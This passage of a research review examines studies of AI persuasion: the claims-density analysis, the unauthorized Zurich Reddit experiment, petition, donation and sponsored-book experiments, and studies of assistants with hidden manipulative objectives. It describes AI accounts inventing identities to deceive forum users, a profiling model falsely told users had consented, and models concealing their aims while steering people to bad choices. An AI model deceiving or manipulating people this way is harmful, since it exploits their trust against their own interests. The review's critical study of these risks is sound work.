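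The essay on competitive debating calls the picture "more mixed" because of this tie, and argues that the verdict depends on what counts as a fair contest. The constrained test compares skill more fairly, but the unconstrained test is more relevant to a campaign choosing between hiring people and running a model, because no human can compose 300 words in a second.

The test changed speed and length together, so it cannot separate their effects. A 90-second delay may also have bored the persuadees or made the AI seem less impressive. Their ratings of the conversation suggest that information mattered most. When the researchers constrained the AI, persuadees' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 to 7 points, and the AI seemed more human.

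### Claims per conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of AI's lead to the number of fact-checkable claims it made. The unconstrained AI made about 37 per conversation and the constrained one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, so false claims seem to have contributed too.

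The two versions of the AI give a rough idea of what more claims might achieve. If the effect grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, then

effect = constant + b × ln(claims)

and b is 4.2 ÷ ln(37/12), or about 3.7. On this curve, one more claim adds about 0.3 points to a conversation with 12 claims, but only 0.1 points to a conversation with 37. Going from 12 claims to 37 roughly triples the number. To gain another 4 points and reach an effect of about 18, the AI would have to triple it again, to about 110.

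People would need much longer to read that many claims. The AI wrote six or seven replies of 294 words each per conversation, or about 1,900 words, with one claim every 52 words. At an assumed reading speed of 240 words per minute, this takes 8 minutes, more than half of a typical 14-minute conversation. At the same density, 110 claims would fill 5,700 words and take 24 minutes to read, and three times as many would take over an hour. But the AI could write more densely. The constrained version made about one claim every 30 words, if its conversations had as many replies, and at that density 110 claims would take about 14 minutes to read.

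Even if people read everything, the curve may flatten beyond the observed range. The researchers mention three reasons why more claims might persuade better. Each claim may add a little, a larger number may make it likelier that one of them suits the listener, or people may simply take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The second explanation implies a much lower limit than the curve does. Suppose one claim in 20 would persuade a given person. The chance that a conversation includes at least one such claim is

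1 − 0.95ⁿ

where n is the number of claims. This gives 46% for 12 claims, 85% for 37 and 99.6% for 110. The first tripling adds 39 percentage points and the second only about 15. If the first is worth 4.2 points of persuasion, the second is worth 1.6, and there is almost nothing left to gain after that.

As in the 2025 experiments, the number of claims was not randomly assigned, but some of the evidence supports a causal role. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, and the relation also held among human persuaders. Words of certainty explained a small part of Claude's advantage in the quiz, but they cannot explain AI's lead here, because AI used fewer words like "absolutely" than the humans did.

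The tie with the coached debaters fits the theory less well. Their increase of 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, implies a rise from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims, which on the curve would give it a lead of about 3.6 points, but it was no more persuasive. The debaters' claims seem to have been more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose or explained them better. The researchers' own analysis weakly supports this. When they included the constrained AI and compared persuaders who made the same number of claims, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI, with an interval from −0.1 to 3.0.

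So the number of claims probably explains much of unconstrained AI's lead over people, but it is a poor basis for predicting how large the effect could become. An experiment that varied only the number of claims, with length and speed held constant, would be a better test.

### The conditions of the contest

Some rules slowed the human persuaders. The researchers disabled copy and paste so nobody could submit AI-written text, and the persuaders could not type while waiting for an answer. A human campaigner with a file of prepared answers could send far more information per minute than the debaters did, and might close part of the gap with the AI.

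All the conversations were also in writing, where AI's speed matters most. The debaters typed about 34 words per minute, including the time they spent thinking. People speak at roughly 150 words per minute, and a talking AI cannot go much faster without becoming hard to follow. If the quantity of information explains AI's lead, the lead should shrink in spoken conversation, although an AI system might still recall more facts. Meeting face to face may also favour humans because of rapport and personal standing. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the difference may be small, since earlier studies found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and that adding attentive listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

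The human persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, but people often discuss politics with friends and take advice from a doctor or colleague they trust. AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against someone whose judgment the listener already values.

Finally, paying the persuadees may have helped the AI more than the human persuaders, because the AI depended on people reading its replies, which were over five times as long. Outside the study, someone who receives a 294-word message from an unknown sender can close it after the first line.

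## The unauthorized Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to test AI on people who were arguing for their own reasons, unlike the volunteers in the debating contests, who had agreed to take part and were paid to read what their opponents wrote. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used AI accounts to post in discussions on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum of almost four million users, without telling anyone on the forum.

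Users of r/ChangeMyView post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who reconsiders or modifies the opinion because of a reply gives the reply's author a mark called a delta. *Winning Arguments* (2016) had already used the forum to study persuasion outside the laboratory, but only by analysing what users had written to each other.

The Zurich team reported its results in an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, and later decided not to publish a full paper. Outsiders therefore have little to work with beyond the abstract and an archive of the AI comments.

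### How the accounts produced a reply

The process was largely automatic:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, screened out posts that nobody could answer without knowing about events after December 2023, when the training data of the oldest model ended.
2. Software randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balanced by topic and reading difficulty. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received a profile of the poster. In the community-styled condition, the reply came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.
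3. For the personalized condition, another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. The system wrote 16 drafts. Generic and personalized drafts came from a combination of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.
5. A language model compared the drafts in a knockout tournament, so the winning draft had beaten four others.
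6. One of the accounts posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes and always between ten minutes and three hours.

A researcher also read every comment to make sure that it was not harmful or unethical.

The researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", as reported in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. They also told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy, presumably so that it would not refuse the task.

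### Invented identities

In a discussion of sexual violence against men, one account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape whom a 22-year-old woman had targeted when he was 15. Another wrote "as a Black man" about the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes all three comments.

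The team's instructions permitted this. According to a document quoted in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025), they prohibited deception and lying about facts and real events, but allowed the model to make up a persona and share details of its past experiences. The two rules are hard to reconcile, because to the reader an invented rape is a lie about a real event. It is also manipulation rather than persuasion, because the reader can't check the story and may feel that questioning it would be cruel.

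Such claims were common. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the AI comments, which Reddit had allowed the forum's moderators to release. In 42.9% of them, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a history as an immigrant or veteran. In 64.7% it appealed to personal experience, and in 74.8% to outside sources such as laws and research reports. Earlier research had found that most human comments on the forum make no claim to authority. But Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI comments with human comments from the same discussions, so part of the difference may come from the topics.

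Willison, a software developer, suspects that the invented identities spoil the comparison between AI and people. Debaters free to invent a life story for each argument might beat debaters who stick to their own, whether they are human or AI. Some human users surely lie too, but nobody knows how many. A first step would be to check whether AI comments with an invented identity earned more deltas than those without one. Jaidka and Ahmed studied only the text of the comments, and the archive does not show which condition or model produced each one.

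### The reported results

The table's percentiles compare the AI's rate with the rates of individual human users who had written at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment. "Experts" are the users in this group who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
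|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community-styled | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

Personalized replies did only 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones. If the three groups were about the same size, that difference has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the experiment provides no real evidence that the profiles helped. The consenting British participants had also been only slightly easier to persuade when the model knew more about them.

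Training on past successes seems to have made the replies less persuasive. The community-styled replies earned deltas about half as often as the generic ones, although the community-styled replies came from a single model and the generic ones from a mixture of three. In the British experiments, fine-tuning on persuasive conversations had barely increased persuasiveness.

The team also reports that no user raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. This suggests that the accounts blended in well, but users could have had suspicions without mentioning them.

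### Which posts count

The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but the team analysed only 478. It excluded the other 55% because they had disappeared from the forum after the AI replied. Excluding them is reasonable if, for example, the posters deleted them before reading any replies. But posters who rejected every argument may have been more likely to delete their posts than posters who awarded a delta, in which case the remaining sample overstates the AI's success rate.

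The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, about half the average rate of 14.6% in the abstract. The table below shows how much the rate depends on the denominator. It assumes the three conditions were the same size, in which case the 478 posts would have earned about 70 deltas (14.6% of 478).

| What is counted | Deltas | Rate |
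|---|---|---|
| The 478 posts in the analysis | about 70 | 14.6% |
| All 1,061 posts, if the others earned no deltas | about 70 | 6.6% |
| All 1,783 comments | 137 | 7.7% |
| The remaining 1,305 comments | about 67 | 5.1% |

If the AI had done equally well everywhere, its 1,783 comments would have earned about 260 deltas. Deleted posts probably explain some of the shortfall, since someone who deletes a post immediately has no chance to award a delta. Repeated replies in the same discussion can explain little of it, because the archive contains 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions. Even if the 251 comments missing from the archive were all follow-ups, leaving them out would raise the rate only to 8.9%. The archive also covers five Reddit forums, so some comments may not have been part of the experiment.

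Both figures could therefore be correct, since they use different denominators. Which one better describes the AI's persuasiveness depends on why the posts disappeared, which the team did not report. The team also did not state whether the human baseline leaves out deleted posts. If it includes them, the comparison is biased in the AI's favour, but if it leaves them out, the same selection may have raised both rates, and the ratio between them could be about right.

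The percentile claims are especially sensitive to this choice. The community-styled replies, at 9.0%, ranked in the 89th percentile of users and the 75th percentile of experts. On the same scale, an overall rate of 7.7% would fall below both of those percentiles, though it would still be almost three times the human baseline.

### The comparison with human users

The team randomized posts among three kinds of AI reply, with no group left without one, so the comparison between AI and human replies was not randomized. Human users choose which posts to answer, and some write a single careless line, whereas the AI always submitted the best of 16 drafts. The percentiles partly address this problem by comparing the AI with regular users individually, but those users also chose their own posts.

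Speed may have helped the AI too, because its replies usually appeared within the first half hour. The team reports that its results held when it controlled for the time between a post and a comment. The team also counted a human comment as earning a delta if the poster awarded one anywhere in the replies beneath it, which favors the humans.

Without a comparison group of posts that received no AI reply, nobody can tell how many people changed their minds because of the AI. Suppose the AI points out an obvious flaw in a post just before 20 people were going to reply. It earns the delta, even though the poster would have changed their mind an hour later anyway. The AI could therefore have a high success rate with almost no effect on opinion.

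A delta is also a coarse measure. The abstract reproduces a discussion in which the poster argued for paying teachers more in subjects with staff shortages. The poster gave one delta while thanking the recipient for pointing out "factors that I previously ignored", and another to someone who proposed better pay for all teachers. Either delta could mark a change of mind or a small concession, and deltas can't be converted into points on a 0–100 scale. The generic replies' rate of 17% therefore can't be compared with the shifts of about 10 points in the conversation experiments.

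The posters were also unusually willing to be persuaded. In defending the experiment, the researchers described the forum as a place "where people ask for arguments against views they hold", whereas most people who see a political argument online have not asked for one. Some users also doubted that all the posters were human, and the team had no way to verify that they were.

The experiment makes it plausible that AI replies can be more persuasive than the average comment on a forum like this one, even when the readers are unpaid. It is much weaker evidence that AI is more persuasive than 98 or 99% of the forum's users, and it doesn't show how far anyone's opinion moved.

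### The claim about existential risk

According to the abstract, the personalized replies came close to "thresholds that experts associate with the emergence of existential AI risks". The claim rests on *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), which classifies AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of tasks on which it does that well. The paper calls a system "exceptional" if it reaches at least the 99th percentile of those adults.

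Morris and colleagues write that many concerns about existential risk are most likely to emerge with systems that perform at the exceptional or superhuman level on most cognitive tasks. A general system that outperforms its human operators at almost everything might deceive them in pursuit of the wrong goal. Morris and colleagues also class some single-skill systems as exceptional, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, but expect the risks from these narrow systems to come mostly from what people do with them.

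The Zurich accounts performed one task, writing replies to posts on a debating forum. A score in the 99th percentile on that task does not meet the threshold, just as Deep Blue's chess did not. Persuasion could still be more dangerous than chess, and Morris and colleagues mention it as a potentially dangerous ability that developers may want to test for. But showing that it is more dangerous would require a separate argument about what a very persuasive system could achieve.

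### OpenAI's test on archived posts

OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of discussions from the same forum, without posting anything there. The moderators said this test showed that such research doesn't require experimenting on people without their consent, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*.

An offline test also has scientific advantages. Researchers can give several models the same post and compare their replies with those that people wrote, so nobody chooses an easy target or gains from replying first. But the original poster never reads the new replies and can't award them a delta. Someone else has to judge how persuasive they are, and such judgments are an imperfect substitute for a change of mind, as in the Oxford-style debates.

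A live experiment with consent might have combined the strengths of both methods. Users could have agreed in advance to receive some replies from AI accounts, without knowing which ones, and software could have randomly assigned each post a human reply, an AI reply or neither. Participants may be more suspicious than usual in such a study, but researchers could at least have asked them afterwards how much their opinions had changed.

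### Complaints and consequences

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators informed the forum on 26 April. The moderators called the experiment psychological manipulation of people who had not consented, filed a complaint with the university and asked it to prevent publication. According to The Decoder, they also objected that the team had moved towards personalization without a new ethics review. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum gladly helps researchers who ask beforehand, and that this team had manipulated its members rather than just observing them.

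The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the experiment. They argued that disclosure would have made it unfeasible and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and they said they had checked every comment for harm. However, according to The Decoder, one account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed, which casts doubt on those checks.

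The need for secrecy might explain why the team did not label each comment, but not why it failed to ask the moderators, who could have kept the experiment confidential. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says that research participants provide a service and must know about the risks, even low ones. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, said the experiment could harm the forum as a whole, because people may stop debating there if they can't trust that the others are human.

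The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the project had yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. The abstract states that the university's ethics committee approved the study. However, a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The committee's recommendations were not legally binding. It has since announced a stricter review process, which will include coordinating with online communities before researchers experiment on them.

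Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Reddit banned the accounts. The university then said that the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish, and that it would investigate how the experiment came about. A Swiss data protection official told Swissinfo she was concerned that the experiment might have broken the law, particularly by profiling users, but that she first had to establish whether to investigate the university or individuals.

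The researchers later apologized again and promised stronger ethical safeguards in future work, according to Community Signal's *University of Zurich researchers conducted an AI persuasion experiment*. A Reddit spokesperson said in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* that the company had improved its automated detection of such accounts. Reddit also increased its efforts to verify that users are human.

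## Effects on behaviour and how long effects last

Changes in the opinions people report are an uncertain guide to whether AI can change what they do. A Reddit user can award a delta, which marks a changed view, with one line of text, and a study volunteer can move a slider from 40 to 50 with even less effort. Neither act costs money or commits the person to anything.

A person's rating can change without their behaviour changing, because many actions are all-or-nothing. A firm opponent who softens by 10 points will still refuse to sign a petition. Even people who are fully convinced may forget to act, put it off, or decide it isn't worth the trouble. Behaviour can also change while the rating stays the same. A strong supporter who has never acted on the issue may need only a link and a nudge.

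Stated intentions are closer to action but have the same weakness. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the election experiments, cautions in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes". How AI compares with human persuaders can also depend on whether intentions or behaviour are measured. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* notes that in Huang and Wang's meta-analysis, AI matched humans at changing behaviour but did worse at changing intentions.

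### Signing real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments that measured behaviour directly. They ran in September 2025 and March 2026 with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Software assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. The treatment group then chatted for about seven minutes with a leading AI model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling or antibiotics.

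Afterwards, participants could say whether they wanted to sign the petition. Those who wanted to could go to a separate website, enter their full name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organization behind it, and click a button to sign. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step.

The table shows how much the persuasive conversation added compared with the control conversation.

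| Behaviour | Experiment | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | 2025 | 12.8 percentage points |
| Signed the petition | 2026 | 19.7 percentage points |
| Share of study bonus donated to the organization | 2025 | 4.9 percentage points |
| Left money with the organization instead of switching it to another charity | 2025 | 11.3 percentage points |
| Chose the organization to receive 25p | 2026 | 6.1 percentage points |
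| Clicks in a task that raised money for it | 2025 | 2.3 clicks |

The donations were small. Participants had a bonus of between 50p and £4, and the conversation made them give about 8p more on average, or 12p more when the bonus was £2 or £4. In the clicking task, they could press a button up to 100 times to raise 3p per click, and the conversation led to extra clicks worth about 7p. The evidence is weakest for this task, the most tedious of the actions, because the effect was no longer significant when the researchers left out one petition, on child poverty.

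Hackenburg and Hewitt's team reviewed other randomized experiments on petitions and found that their own effects on signing were as large as or larger than many of those from face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. But the earlier experiments varied widely in setting, and few paid people to sit through the appeal.

### Eight ways of asking

The 2026 experiment compared eight persuasive strategies. One gave people facts about the issue, an approach that had changed attitudes most in earlier research. Another gave evidence of what a single person's action achieves. Five drew on the psychology of turning intentions into actions: stirring empathy and outrage, having people make a concrete plan to sign, telling them they are the kind of person who acts on their values, leading them from small commitments to larger ones, and having them imagine regretting doing nothing. The eighth let the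 model choose freely among the other seven.

The free-choice strategy worked best, raising signing by 23.7 percentage points. Concrete plans added 21.2 points, escalating commitments 20.6, and facts about the issue 16.2. Even the weakest strategy had a clear effect, so the choice of strategy mattered much less than whether the conversation took place. Some of the techniques also rely on emotional pressure, and the model hid its purpose throughout, so not all the extra signatures can be attributed to persuasion in the strict sense.

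Better strategies explain only part of the improvement from 12.8 to 19.7 points. Both experiments included the instruction to give facts about the issue, and the effect of that instruction rose from about 12 points to 16. Newer models or different petitions may explain that increase.

### Attitudes and actions move separately

Hackenburg and colleagues did not find that the conditions that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. If people signed because the conversation had changed their opinion, the two effects should have been larger in the same conditions.

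These correlations come from very few data points. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a fairly strong relation could have gone unnoticed. Each signing rate also has a margin of error of up to 5 percentage points, because the 15 conditions had about 430 people each, and noise of this kind pulls a correlation towards zero.

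The results on information are stronger evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things. Across conditions, how much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on attitudes (0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments), but weakly and negatively with the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). In the first experiment, the instruction to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but signing rose by about the same amount under both.

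This limits what we can learn about behaviour from the contests with debaters and canvassers. AI seems to have won those contests largely by making more factual claims, which might help less when the aim is to get someone to act. A developer who tests only how well models change attitudes could also miss the ones that are best at getting people to act.

Attitudes changed mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Political scientists call changing people's views persuasion and getting supporters to act mobilization. The analysis was exploratory, but the researchers checked that the pattern did not arise merely because supporters had no room to move up the attitude scale.

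Lin and colleagues report a similar split among voters in the United States. Chatbots raised the stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale among supporters of the candidate they promoted, but did not significantly change it among the rival's supporters. In Canada, the main analysis showed no significant increase among either candidate's supporters, and in Poland it showed one only among supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski. Many participants had already said they were certain to vote, so their answers could not go any higher.

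### The donation contest

In the last of their contests between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations instead of opinions. They chose Save the Children as the cause because the canvassing firm had raised more than £800,000 for it between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to one of 18 canvassers or to Claude Opus 4.6, typically for ten minutes, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity.

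Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus (about 21p per person), and the canvassers raised them by 6.6% (about 7p). The difference was 14.7 percentage points, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI, and donors also gave more.

The researchers told Claude to rely on one approach, explaining what a donation achieves. Yet the people being persuaded rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques in the questionnaire, with the largest difference in helping them form a concrete plan. The researchers suggest that the ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. The questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to why Claude raised more money.

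AI's effect here was also over four times the 4.9 points in the petition experiment. Claude asked for the donation itself, on behalf of a famous charity, whereas the earlier models mainly asked for a signature. The canvassers again worked in writing, which was not their usual medium.

### Steering a choice of book

Sellers rarely need to change customers' convictions, only to influence their choice between similar products. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this kind of influence on 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks. Participants picked a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Software had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

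| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first in neutral language | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that promoted them | 61.2% |
| Chatbot that promoted them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% |

Random picking would give 20%. Conversation alone added little, so nearly all of the effect came from the instruction to persuade. The models described sponsored books at greater length and in glowing terms, but the caveats and flat descriptions they gave other books best predicted success. Customers can hardly notice when a chatbot withholds enthusiasm from the other books, although they can check a false claim about a book.

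The warning and labels told people about the promotion itself, not just that they were talking to an AI. They lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Based on the reported standard errors, the interval runs from about a 1-point increase to a 12.5-point decrease, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Without labels, only 22% of people who used the openly promotional chatbot reported any bias, and 15% did when the chatbot hid its intent.

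Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues read this as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction. But the books cost $7.40 on average, and most people in every condition still took the dollar, which suggests that they did not much want the book. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the conditions with persuasion, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, and by about 1 point with the search page.

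Most participants probably had no firm preference among thousands of books, so the effect of nearly 40 percentage points does not show that the chatbots overcame much resistance.

### From cheap actions to costly ones

All of these experiments made it easy to act. Signing the petition took a few clicks, the donation came out of a small bonus, and people decided right after the conversation, before they could forget about it or talk it over with a friend. The results show that AI can get people to take real actions under those conditions, but not how well it could persuade them to make a large donation, get vaccinated or break workplace rules.

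A simple model shows why it is hard to predict effects on demanding actions from effects on easy ones. Suppose people's motivation to act follows a bell curve, they act if it exceeds a threshold that is higher for more demanding actions, and a conversation raises everyone's motivation by half a standard deviation. If the action is so easy that half of them would do it anyway, the conversation raises the share who act by 19 percentage points, from 50% to 69%. If the threshold is three standard deviations above the average, the conversation raises the share by about half a point, from 0.13% to 0.62%.

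The high-stakes action has still become almost five times as common. This would be a poor result for a charity, but it might be enough for someone who can approach thousands of people and needs only one to act. However, the model assumes that the conversation is equally effective whatever the stakes, and people probably think harder, check more and consult others before doing something that could lose them their job.

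### What remains after weeks and months

How long persuasion lasts may not matter when someone acts immediately, for example by signing a petition, because the signature stays even if the signer loses interest. But a vote comes weeks or months after most campaign conversations, so an effect that has faded by then does little to help the candidate. Follow-up surveys have produced rather different figures for how long effects last.

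| Outcome | Time since conversation | What remained of AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| British policy attitudes (GPT-4o) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| US candidate preference | 1 month | About a third |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | The reduction was still present |
| British policy attitudes (contests with experts) | 5–10 months | About 14% |
| New donation to Save the Children | About 4.5 months | Nothing detectable |

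The first figure comes from the 2025 British conversation experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants who had talked to GPT-4o. Rand gave AFP a higher figure for Britain, around half. For the US voters, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that roughly one-third of the initial effect remained, or about one point, since the initial effect was only a few points.

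The longest follow-up took place in September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people who had talked to AI, debaters, canvassers or laypeople. In the three studies on policy attitudes, 2,782 of the 4,055 responded, most of them about ten months after their conversation. Among them, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The difference between AI and human persuaders shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5.

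About four and a half months after the donation contest, persuadees received a new £1 bonus. Neither those who had talked to Claude nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group, so there was no evidence that the conversations had created a lasting habit of giving.

The difference in delay explains part of the gap between the figures, but the effects do not seem to fade at a constant rate. If 40% of an effect remained after one month and the same proportion survived each further month, 1% would be left after five months and about 0.01% after ten. The September survey found that far more remained. This suggests that most of an effect disappears within weeks while a small part lasts much longer, although the comparison combines studies with different models and participants.

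How long an effect lasts probably also depends on the subject. In the conspiracy experiments, the chatbot rebutted each participant's own evidence, and someone who learns that this evidence was wrong may have no reason to return to the belief. The policy experiments assigned people an issue that many of them had perhaps hardly thought about, and they may have forgotten the arguments. Voters also keep hearing from the other side during a campaign.

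A much smaller study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), reports that shifts in moral judgments persisted after 14 to 16 days. Only 47 people completed the follow-up, and the sample size was chosen to detect large effects, so the study provides little evidence about how much of a typical-sized effect lasts.

People who return for a follow-up may also differ from those who don't. In the September survey, return rates were similar for people who had talked to AI and to humans, and AI's lead remained after correcting for dropouts. That follow-up was not preregistered, which weakens the evidence for AI's small remaining lead more than the evidence for the large drop in its effect. Lin and colleagues assumed that the effect had vanished in everyone who didn't return, and still found significant persistence.

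Politeness towards the researchers does not easily explain the part of the effect that lasted, since few people would remember after ten months which answer the researchers had seemed to want. For the part that disappeared, a follow-up cannot show whether people changed their minds and then drifted back, or overstated the change soon after the conversation.

It also cannot establish that AI's influence lasts longer than a human's. AI kept 14% of its effect and the human persuaders 5%, but the interval for the humans reaches 1.9 points, about a quarter of their original effect. The safer conclusion is that AI's effect did not fade noticeably faster than the humans' effect. One might have expected it to fade faster if AI's rapid, fact-filled messages had left people little time to think.

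### Whether repeated conversations add up

The experiments so far mostly measure one conversation per topic, whereas millions of people talk to a chatbot every day. If each conversation on a topic adds the same effect and a fixed share of it survives until the next, the total levels off at

long-run effect = e ÷ (1 − r)

where e is the effect of one conversation and r the share that survives. With an effect of 10 points and 40% left after a month, a monthly conversation would lead to a peak of about 17 points. With weekly conversations, r would be about 0.8 if the decay were steady, and the peak would be 50 points, enough to turn a firm opponent into a supporter.

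That second figure is probably far too high. Effects seem to fade fastest at the start, so less than 80% of an effect may remain after the first week. A chatbot that returns to the same subject will also run out of new arguments, and people may become warier, as quiz takers seemed to do with Claude.

Growing trust could instead make people easier to persuade. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as more competent and useful with each session, felt closer to it, and told it more about themselves. The study did not test whether they also became easier to persuade. Salvi and colleagues think repeated use in shopping might build either trust or scepticism.

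*Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset that begins to address the question. 770 Italian adults discussed the same topic with an AI model once a week for four weeks. But only about 64 people were assigned to each combination of the four models and three topics, too few to detect modest differences between combinations. A firmer answer would require randomly assigning a large number of people to either one persuasive conversation or many, then measuring both groups months after their last conversation.

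## Experiments on manipulation

Experiments on political persuasion measure how far people's views move towards an assigned position, but seldom test whether the change is good for them. Manipulation is better measured against people's own interests, because the worry is that a chatbot will lead them into choices that harm them. Since 2025, researchers have tested this with assistants that secretly promote one option and with companion chatbots that discourage users from leaving.

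### Assistants with a hidden objective

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to different versions of GPT-4o for advice on either shopping or emotional problems. Each person worked through three invented situations, each with four options, only one of which was good.

The shoppers chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop for a customer with a fixed budget. One bad option resembled a scam. It had an attractive price and few or no reviews, and it was sold only by pre-order. Another had needless features and cost too much. The third looked cheap, but its subscription fees would exceed the budget over time. In the emotional situations, such as a conflict with a close friend, the good option was to tackle the problem, and the bad ones were to avoid it, vent about it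 or blame oneself.

Participants rated the options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. The neutral assistant had instructions to serve the user's interests. The manipulative assistant had a secret scoring system that awarded 100 points for steering the user to one bad option, 50 for either of the other two bad options, and nothing for the good one. A third assistant had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency. All three had information about the participant's personality traits.

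The table shows how often participants switched to a bad option or to the good one.

| Assistant | Shopping: to a bad option | Shopping: to the good option | Emotional: to a bad option | Emotional: to the good option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different shopping figures, 62.3% for the manipulative assistant and 35.8% for the neutral one, a gap of 26.5 percentage points rather than 33. The gap is large either way, but participants had little reason to resist. They were spending an imaginary customer's money on products without brand names, and even the neutral assistant left many of them with a worse choice than before.

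The list of tactics made no measurable difference. But with about 39 people in each group and three decisions per person, that comparison has a margin of error of about 13 points, even if every decision was independent. GPT-4o could also have used similar tactics without the list.

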